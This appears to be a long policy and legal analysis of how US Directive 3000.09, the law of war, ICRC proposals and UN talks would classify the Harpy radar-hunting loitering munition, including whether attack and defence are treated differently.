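- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

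Weapons exempted as defensive still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal checks, and officials are supposed to document why each one is exempt. American policy thus requires less senior-level review for defensive weapons, but still allows attacking weapons into service if the required officials approve them.

### A Harpy sent to search an area

The directive covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", which clearly includes the Harpy. It does not cover mines, so the US Navy could acquire something like the PMK-2 torpedo mine without consulting it. Neither version of the directive explains why mines are excluded.

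Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can select targets and attack them on its own after someone has switched it on. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A Harpy does this when it picks out one radar to dive on, so it is autonomous unless the crew had already selected the target or group of targets.

The crew chooses the radar types and the area, but this does not make the Harpy semi-autonomous or exempt it from the review. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that its operator has selected. The 2023 glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes types of target, such as a particular model of tank. Restricting the attack to an area on a map does not turn a type of radar into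 a discrete group, since the crew does not know which radars are in that area, or whether there are any.

The argument was more plausible under the 2012 text, which used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, had co-written the 2015 survey that singled out the Harpy. According to Inside Defense, he told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and made fairly minor clarifications. But defining that phrase settles how the policy classifies the Harpy, and given Horowitz's earlier work, it is hard to believe he overlooked this.

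The classification is less obvious when a crew knows that a particular air-defence regiment has moved into the area, but not where its radars are. The regiment is a discrete group, like a formation of tanks, so an operator could plausibly select it. But the drone only matches signals, so it can't distinguish this regiment's radars from others of the same model. The launch would be semi-autonomous only if the crew had good reason to think no other radars of that model were nearby.

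The exemptions for autonomous weapons don't cover the Harpy either. The one for local defence is for intercepting attacks, which doesn't include striking a radar on the ground. The weapon would also have to be operator-supervised, meaning that an operator could stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but the original Harpy's crew can't do this.

The 2012 text exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, "such as some forms of electronic attack". The Harpy does not qualify because it works by exploding, even though the text's glossary counts anti-radiation weapons as a form of electronic attack. A drone that circled over a radar and only jammed it would qualify. The 2023 text keeps the exemption but drops the reference to electronic attack.

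A Harpy that searches an area therefore needs senior review, which normally means approval before development and again before fielding. The directive requires both approvals for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field. Since IAI finished developing the original Harpy long ago, a purchase of finished drones might need only the approval before fielding. Palladyne's plan to adapt the drones for American forces would make it harder to justify skipping the first approval. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so the Army could try out a Harpy without the fielding approval.

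The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In the 2012 version, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, but the policy separately requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they acquire.

### A Harpy launched at one known radar

Suppose a satellite has located a single radar and the crew sends a Harpy to destroy it. The Harpy is hard to classify here because the directive's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on to a target after launch. To qualify, the crew must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the "acquisition basket", the area where the seeker can pick up a target, when the seeker switches on. A Harpy crew might meet this condition with a small search area, a short flight and only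 one radar type in the library.

The Harpy's design means it may attack a radar other than the one its operator selected. Its seeker can stay on for hours, long enough for another mobile radar to move into range. If the selected radar stops transmitting, the drone returns to its search pattern, and the next matching signal could come from a different radar. The attack on one chosen target would then have become an area search, without anyone having decided on the change.

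The 2023 directive also requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The Harpy is built to search for targets, so it would not qualify for this exemption even if an army had only ever fired it at known radars.

Because of the word "intended", a buyer could record the Harpy as exempt by writing into its doctrine a promise to use the drone only against located radars. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons in service can run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

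A promise not to use the Harpy for searching should not be enough to exempt it, because searching is the drone's main purpose and a crew could go back to it by programming a larger area. The case for an exemption would be much stronger if the manufacturer removed that option from the planning software. The directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but enforcing this rule depends on someone noticing a violation.

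### Is it only a slow homing missile?

One objection is that the directive would treat the Harpy differently from a HARM merely because the Harpy flies slowly. After all, the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets by itself, provided that an operator decides which ones to engage.

It is true that speed plays no part in the definitions. What matters is whether the crew has selected the target, and a larger search area makes it harder to keep other radars of the same type out of the acquisition basket. A rough calculation shows how much harder. Suppose that, besides the radar the crew wants to hit, there is one other radar of the same type for every 1,000 square kilometres, scattered at random, and that all of them transmit at some point. The chance that an area of A square kilometres contains none of these other radars is then:

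e^(−A ÷ 1,000)

The chance is about 95 percent for the 50 square kilometres assumed earlier for a missile, 37 percent for a search of 1,000 square kilometres, and less than 1 percent for 5,000. These densities are invented, like those in the earlier example, but where the enemy has many similar radars, no realistic density would make the wide search comparable to the missile shot.

By the same arithmetic, a Harpy confined to 50 square kilometres would do as well as the missile, at least on a flight too short for other radars to move in. So the objection holds for a Harpy used like a HARM, but not for the use that IAI advertises. The distinction also doesn't apply only to slow propeller drones. Tacit Rainbow, the jet-powered American equivalent, would have needed senior review too if the directive had existed in the 1980s. LOCAAS in its original form would also have needed review, though the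 version with an operator could have avoided it if the operator chose every target and the munition had no other mode.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2023

According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the approval process. Experts who spoke to the outlet thought it made the process easier to understand without imposing major new limits, but that description understates how much the exemptions changed.

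| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of bases | Local defence of crewed bases | Also networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Defence of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft | By weapons on board | By weapons on board or networked with them |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt if operator-supervised |
| Permitted targets of defensive weapons | Anything except people | Materiel targets |
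| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Excludes a mere type of target |
| Weapons with both modes | No explicit rule | Need senior review unless their use is exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not select new targets if communications fail | No separate rule |

Some of these changes tightened the policy. The rule on weapons with both modes covers a drone designed to carry on by itself when jamming cuts its link, which the 2012 text dealt with in a separate sentence. Other changes loosened it. The 2012 text required the automatic gun to be at the base or on the ship it was protecting, but since 2023 it can be somewhere else on the network.

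The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters most for radar-hunting drones. It covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets for "defending" drones and robot vessels on operations. Unlike the exemption for crewed bases and ships, it is not limited to "local defense" or to intercepting an attack.

In a hypothetical case, the US military sends Mini Harpys ahead of reconnaissance drones entering hostile airspace, to destroy any radar that could guide missiles at the drones. An operator watches the Mini Harpys and can call off each dive. The radars are materiel targets, and an officer could say that destroying them defends the drones. On a literal reading of the policy, the Pentagon could field the Mini Harpy for this use without senior review, although it would be doing exactly what a Harpy does.

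Officials may read the exemption more narrowly, and its drafters were probably thinking of a robot boat that shoots at incoming missiles. Still, the wording allows suppression of enemy air defences to count as defence when the aircraft it protects are uncrewed. This is some evidence that "defensive" can become a convenient label, though the evidence would be much stronger if the Pentagon were known to have used the exemption this way.

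| Weapon and use | Likely classification in 2023 | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed warship | Operator-supervised local defence | No |
| HARM fired at a radar the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harop with no autonomous mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpy searching an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy sent at one known radar | Perhaps semi-autonomous for that shot, but the drone can still search | Yes, on the better reading |
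| Mini Harpy with both modes, used for strikes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mini Harpy with an operator's veto, protecting drones | Operator-supervised, arguably defensive | Arguably not |

The original Harpy could not use the exemption for weapons that protect drones because no one supervises it. A reliable data link would allow supervision, so Palladyne's proposed networking software could affect how the Harpy could legally enter American service as well as how it performs.

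### What the reviewers must check

If a Harpy went to senior review, it could pass. Before development, officials must verify that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and that it otherwise stops or requests operator input. The Harpy's programmed area and limited fuel would help it meet this requirement. Officials must also verify that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets. Because the Harpy cannot detect a school under a radar, meeting this second requirement would depend almost entirely on the plan.

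Before the military fields a weapon, reviewers must have evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The Department of Defense's glossary lists decoys among the causes of failure, so a Harpy that dived on a decoy transmitter would count as having failed even if its seeker worked perfectly. The tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly after unwanted behaviour. This should be one of the easier requirements for the Harpy to meet, because correcting an emitter library is simpler than retraining a neural network.

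The Harpy would have the most trouble with the requirements on communication with its operators. Reviewers must verify that operators get "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Harpy with no link can't report its status or receive instructions after launch. Its makers could argue that feedback and procedures before launch are enough, but that would be a generous reading of the requirements for a drone that may fly for hours.

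The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and states that this does not mean never engaging. An approved Harpy might need another review if the Air Force gave it substantially different targets or algorithms, or expected the enemy to use substantially different countermeasures. Adding one more radar type to its library would probably not require a new review, but adding a camera that recognises trucks surely would.

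The review's criteria cover control, reliability, testing and law, but not whether the weapon is for attack or defence. Officials consider that beforehand, to decide whether the weapon needs the review. If the Pentagon objected to automating attack as such, one would expect an attack role to be a ground for refusal, or at least a criterion.

### A review with no public record

By 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review. Nine months after the directive was revised, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still keeping quiet about reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive to particular weapons.

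The silence has more than one possible explanation. The Pentagon may have approved several weapons in secret. Programme managers may instead have added an operator to every weapon that would otherwise have needed approval from three senior officials, in which case the review has restrained automated attack without rejecting anything. Less reassuringly, they may have classified weapons capable of autonomous attack as semi-autonomous and relied on doctrine to keep operators in control. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is closest to the truth because they don't have even a count of the weapons reviewed.

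U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is likely to last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. Another part of the section adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

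This would expose an attempt to rush a Harpy into service under a waiver, at least to the committees. But a decision that the Harpy was semi-autonomous and had never needed the review would escape this outside scrutiny, because it requires no waiver.

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon weapons and tools that use AI, including some that identify targets automatically. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

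The survey suggests that the senior review's requirements for monitoring and trained staff could be hard to meet in practice. It doesn't show that anyone has evaded the review, because those guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are weaker than a directive, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. Liang reports that the department's testing office, which has a large role in the directive, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in 2026.

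### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang infers that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. NPR reports that Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX the same month that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

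The order led to the dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He did not object to automated attack in principle, and his concern about reliability would also apply to a defensive gun run by such a system. It has little bearing on the Harpy, which by public accounts compares radar signals with a fixed library.

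On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year thereafter. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. With annual reviews, its exemptions could widen gradually, as they did in 2023, without any single change attracting much attention.

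The memorandum tells the national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A crew can neither monitor nor correct a Harpy in flight. If the new directive applied this definition strictly, and if the Harpy's signal matching counted as AI, the drone could face a stricter test than it does now, for reasons unrelated to whether it is used for attack or defence.

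The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but no updated directive appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released. Until a new text is published, the 2023 wording remains the latest public basis for classifying the Harpy.

When a new text appears, the Harpy's treatment will depend on a few phrases. If the Pentagon allowed a type of target within a set area to count as a specific target group, an area search would become semi-autonomous and the Harpy would escape the review. It would also escape if the Pentagon exempted all attacks on materiel targets, or broadened the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and no longer required supervision. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would matter if networked Harpys began passing targets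 to each other.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He added that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into such an attack so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. A radar-hunting drone would be an obvious candidate for this, because a decoy might steer it. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

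Gallego's letter says the 2023 directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination", which slightly overstates what the directive requires. A weapon must stop or seek an operator's input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, but the directive does not give every operator the power to call off an attack.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further. Its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review into law. According to Liang, it would also require that autonomous weapons allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they select targets. An original Harpy with no data link could hardly meet these requirements, even if three officials were willing to approve it, though a Mini Harpy with a dependable veto might.

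The Senate draft would therefore be stricter on the Harpy than any version of the directive so far, because the weapon has no operator, not because its mission is offensive. H.R. 9729, the House bill, differs by exempting weapons that intercept incoming attacks. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill is milder than the Senate draft. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the detail to the department. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would pass Congress.

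The Pentagon is also building an organisation that will want such weapons quickly. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners intend to discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces, and the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

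Under the 2023 directive, the command would still need the senior review if it bought its own weapons. The directive applies to combatant commands as well as the armed services, and fielding a weapon triggers the review however the Pentagon acquires it. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when a commander's need is urgent enough, and the Pentagon is now supposed to be rewriting the directive.

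## Does the law of war treat attack and defence differently?

The US directive makes approval easier for automatic weapons that defend something, but the law of war has no such rule. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks in Article 49(1) as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Under this definition, a ship's gun that fires at an incoming missile carries out an attack, as does a Harpy that dives on a radar.

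The definition matters because most of the duties that protect civilians apply to "attacks". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, explains these duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The crew of the ship's gun and the crew of the Harpy have the same three duties.

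International law does distinguish self-defence from aggression, but in a separate set of rules that govern when a state may use force at all. Those rules judge the state's decision to fight, not the weapon. A country resisting an invasion may send Harpys against the invader's radars, and the invader's warships may shoot down missiles fired at them. Who started the war does not change either side's duties to civilians.

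Israel, the United States, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, while China and South Korea have. The ICRC regards the three duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel and the United States accept the basic duties but dispute some of the details.

The same duties can still lead to different results for attackers and defenders. A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A gun crew with ten seconds before impact can check very little, while a Harpy crew usually has hours to plan. The law therefore makes some allowance for urgency, which may be part of why the defensive condition sounds like a legal rule. But an attacker with only seconds to act would get the same allowance, and a base commander who had all day to move civilians out of the line of fire would not.

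### What a commander must know before launch

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal judgment. It cites as precedent the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, a commander launching a Harpy must judge at launch every strike the drone might make, anywhere in its area and at any time during its flight.

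Distinction is the easiest duty to meet when using a Harpy. An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military "by nature". Others become targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. A hotel where troops are sleeping, for example, stops being a target when they leave. A military radar will probably still be military when the drone arrives, but an airport radar that helps the enemy's air force today may be guiding only airliners tomorrow, so a careful planner would leave it out of the drone's library.

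The commander must also know what else could set the weapon off. In the ICRC's view, activating an autonomous weapon without knowing this is an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon happens to hit a military target. A crew that knows the enemy's radars but has not checked which civilian radars in the area have similar signals would fail this test. The ICRC also expects users to understand how the weapon responds to deception, which for a Harpy means decoy transmitters.

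Proportionality requires more information, because the commander has to estimate civilian harm at places the drone has not yet chosen. This information goes out of date at different rates. A map of hospitals may be accurate for months and a count of families sheltering in a village for a few days, but the location of traffic or a parked radar truck can change within minutes. For a nine-hour Harpy NG flight, the planner needs information that will still be true at the end, or an area so empty that changes won't matter.

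The military advantage is easier to estimate. The ICRC gives an example close to a Harpy mission, in which an armed force launches autonomous loitering weapons at enemy radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. The ICRC accepts that the commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole assault. Destroying a minor radar can therefore count as a greater advantage than it would alone, provided the assault has definite limits.

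The ICRC is much stricter about harm. It wants every possible strike to be proportionate, not just the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar is equally likely to be at any of 20 sites. A strike would kill 10 civilians at one site, which is beside a clinic, and nobody at the other 19, which are deserted. The average is half a death per strike, which a commander might well call acceptable for an air-defence radar. Under the ICRC's approach, the strike beside the clinic has to be lawful by itself. If 10 deaths would be excessive, the commander must exclude the clinic from the search area or not launch.

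The ICRC's approach seems better, because with averaging a commander could lower the expected harm just by searching a wider area. Adding 20 more deserted sites would halve the average, but a strike beside the clinic would be just as deadly. One objection is that the treaty covers harm that attackers may *expect*, and nobody expects every remote possibility. The ICRC partly allows for this by asking commanders to consider only reasonably foreseeable changes, which surely include one with a one-in-twenty chance.

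Lawyers who defend weapons like the Harpy usually start from the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a lawful one. Schmitt's argument for autonomous weapons depends on this distinction, and so does Crootof's view that a commander can weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage before launch. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Harpy probably passes this test, since it attacks only emitters whose signals match its library, and planners can send it over desert or open sea. The ICRC draws the same distinction and is most worried about machine-learning weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict or explain.

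Boor and Nowrot doubted that such weapons would have much lawful use. To support that view, they need only show that planners seldom have good enough information about a large area for long enough, not that the Harpy is unlawful everywhere. That claim is about intelligence and geography as much as law, and it is quite convincing for a long flight over a populated region but not for an hour over a closely watched stretch of sea.

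### An attack that no one can call off

Attackers who discover that a target is not military, or that a strike would harm civilians excessively, must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The original Harpy's crew has no known way to do either after launch.

The Harpy's long flight weakens the comparison with artillery that its defenders can make. They can argue that artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. They can add that the duty to call off an attack covers only what is feasible, and that calling off a Harpy is not feasible once it is in the air. But very little can become apparent while a shell is falling, whereas during a Harpy's flight headquarters may learn that refugees have entered the area or that the fighting has stopped, and be unable to act on it.

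The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If commanders could use a weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may in some circumstances require them to. An army that owned both Harpys and Mini Harpys would therefore struggle to justify launching a Harpy near a town, because a Mini Harpy operator can call off the dive. The launch would be easier to justify if enemy jamming had made the operator's link useless, or if there were no civilians for many kilometres.

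In the ICRC's view, instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues while the attack is under way. This is another problem for the Harpy, whose crew gives all its instructions before the attack. The drone does break off if the radar stops transmitting, but the ICRC does not accept that a technical feature alone can fulfil a duty that belongs to people.

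The ICRC does not conclude that every weapon without a recall function is illegal, but it would require such a weapon to have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that shuts it down once it no longer serves its purpose. This is a lower standard than requiring that an attack can be cancelled, because a drone set to destroy itself at nightfall may still hit the wrong target before then.

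### What the Red Cross wants to add

The ICRC thinks existing law already severely restricts autonomous weapons, but that states disagree too much about how. In May 2021 it called for new binding rules, citing mainly the difficulty of anticipating and limiting what these weapons do (ICRC, 2021). *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, summarises the proposal, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate all others.

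The ICRC's 2025 paper kept this structure and described the regulations in more detail. The ban on targeting people would not apply to a Harpy, since it targets radars. The ban on unpredictable weapons probably would not apply either. The remaining limits would affect it as follows.

| Proposed limit | Harpy searching an area |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Met if the library contains only military radars |
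| Limited area and duration | The crew sets the area, but a flight can last for hours; the ICRC gives no maximum |
| Limited number of strikes | One per drone, though a crew can launch many drones |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Possible at sea or in desert; hard to guarantee elsewhere |
| Supervision and the ability to intervene, as far as feasible | Not met by the original Harpy |
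| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation where intervention is not feasible | Ynetnews reports a planned crash for the Harpy NG; less clear for the original |

None of these limits depends on whether the weapon is used for attack or defence. The ICRC lists the development of "offensive" weapons (its quotation marks), such as loitering munitions, among the trends that worry it, but its concern is that armed forces will use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more situations.

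The requirement for human supervision would probably give IAI the most trouble. The ICRC wants a person to be able to intervene "to the maximum extent feasible", and IAI already sells the Mini Harpy with that ability. Since the company could hardly argue that a data link is technically impossible, it would have to argue that the link fails too often where customers need the Harpy.

### The UN talks up to December 2026

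Governments have discussed new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They assigned the work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft dated 18 December, contained no separate standard for defensive weapons. It would have allowed a carefully planned Harpy mission. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, so a drone that no one could recall might comply by destroying itself.

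A new draft followed in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The group had included that limit in earlier versions but later dropped it. The ICRC's examples of such objects included military radars. Even with both additions, a Harpy with a properly restricted library would still have been aiming at a permitted kind of target.

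The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By the UN's automatic transcript, the chair said earlier in the final session that the definition of an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them. The chair added that a weapon is still covered if people choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack.

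The last point describes a Harpy almost exactly. Like the US directive's definition, the UN definition distinguishes a particular formation of targets from a type of target. But the directive exempts some weapons based on how their owners intend to use them, whereas the UN definition depends on what a weapon can do. An army that promised to fire its Harpys only at known radars would probably still own an autonomous weapon in the UN sense, and so would a navy with an automatic gun, whatever it was defending. The December draft left open the possibility of excluding "certain types of systems" later, and Turkey pointed out that the final paragraph also leaves room for future understandings, so an exemption for air defences remains possible.

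On the last day of the UN talks, American and Russian diplomats weakened the restrictions on the weapons the text covers. Tan Jingjing's (2026) article for China's state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post investigation into how this happened. The diplomats, with about 10 lawyers on each side, rewrote the text in a closed meeting, too fast for smaller delegations to keep up. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review military targets identified by an AI system before a strike.

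The last of these deletions matters most for the Harpy. If its signal matching counted as AI, no Harpy search could have met a requirement for human review. Removing the words "predictable" and "reliable" matters less for a drone with a fixed library of radar signals than for one that recognises trucks by their appearance.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the final text incomplete but good enough to start negotiating a treaty. The review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to do so. Løvold's newsletter report, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), is openly critical of the result. The report says that early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any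 negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty kept softening the proposal through the night of 20 November. It still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning, but both had been removed by half past three. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition, though according to Løvold, Russia held out longest over the final wording.

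As of early December 2026, the UN text covers the Harpy but does not forbid it or place any binding limit on it, though existing law still applies to every launch.

### Israel, the United States and China

Israel has long argued at the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and a new treaty is unnecessary. This position is convenient for the country that makes the Harpy, but it is also consistent, because Israel would keep the same duties for attacking and defending weapons and so does not need to call the drone "defensive" to justify it.

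The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient. This position is in slight tension with its own directive, which requires more review for a Harpy than for a ship's gun. The two are compatible if the United States regards the extra review as a policy choice it can change on its own and does not want other countries to turn it into law.

China has sounded more favourable to a ban, but its definition is narrow. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A Harpy may have the first three features, but it relies on a fixed library of radar signals, so it is neither indiscriminate nor able to learn. China described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time,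 which excludes the original Harpy. The drone that China bought in the 1990s therefore falls between the two categories, and China could decide later how to classify it.

Turkey, the largest buyer in SIPRI's register, took more care to protect its options. At the September session, its delegate said that references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, according to the UN's transcript. A Harpy crew could describe its work that way, but Turkey now makes its own loitering munitions and may not have had the Harpy in mind.

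### Does owning a Harpy make it lawful?

Crootof argued in 2015 that fielded weapons such as the Harpy show that states accept some autonomous weapons. A rule of customary law forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires or permits it. Dozens of countries had automatic weapons, several had bought Harpys, and other governments had not protested that these weapons were illegal. A customary ban on weapons that so many states own openly would therefore be surprising.

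The usual reply is that silence about a little-noticed weapon is not consent. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, took a similar view in its 2018 conclusions on customary law. It said that a state's failure to react can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

The reply is persuasive for the Harpy's first two decades, because a country that was not the drone's target had little reason to complain. Even the American officials who studied the Harpy during the China dispute were objecting to China as a customer, which shows little about whether they thought the weapon was legal.

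The reply is weaker now than it was before formal UN discussions began in 2014. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the Harpy is a standard example, yet no government appears to have formally called it unlawful. Many have instead asked for new rules. That doesn't prove they consider the Harpy legal, because a state may want a treaty to clarify a ban it thinks already exists. But it is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that all such weapons are already forbidden.

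The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs, but its definition leaves out some weapons with fewer than ten of them. The ICRC explains that each small bomb in these weapons must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and must be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The negotiators deliberately left room for munitions that find their own targets in an attack, which is a much more considered form of acceptance than a failure to protest. They exempted these munitions only from that ban, so the ordinary duties under the law of war still apply.

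Crootof's argument is therefore strong against the claim that customary law bans every autonomous weapon. Such a ban would require states generally to avoid these weapons because they think the law requires it, and the Harpy's owners plainly don't avoid them. The argument is weaker as proof that states have approved of Harpys searching large areas for hours. Only a few countries own the drone, there is little confirmed evidence of how they use it, and a government can buy a weapon without accepting that every way of using it is lawful.

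States can also withdraw their acceptance of a weapon. They restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty that most states joined. That treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, although armies use both kinds mainly to defend ground.

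## What do the automatic weapons that armed forces accept have in common?

The law of war gives attackers and defenders the same duties, so it does not explain why most automatic weapons are defensive. Comparing the weapons that armed forces have accepted may help more. If commanders object to automating attack as such, those weapons should all be defensive. But if "defensive" is shorthand for other conditions, the weapons should all meet those conditions, whatever their purpose.

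### Seven weapons compared

The standard example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls it and switches on its automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a person could track. Scharre and Horowitz group Patriot and the American warship system Aegis with such guns as supervised defences, but these two systems defend whole areas, reach much farther and can shoot at crewed aircraft.

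The encapsulated torpedo mine is harder to classify as defensive or offensive. The American version, CAPTOR, which the navy has since retired, was anchored in deep water. According to Military Periscope, a military reference service, its container held a torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine* adds that it could distinguish submarines from surface ships and attacked only submerged targets. Its method was similar to the Harpy's, but it used sound instead of radio. Aircraft and submarines laid CAPTORs in barriers, which suggests a defensive purpose, but Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes the planned successor as part of the US Navy's "offensive mining capability".

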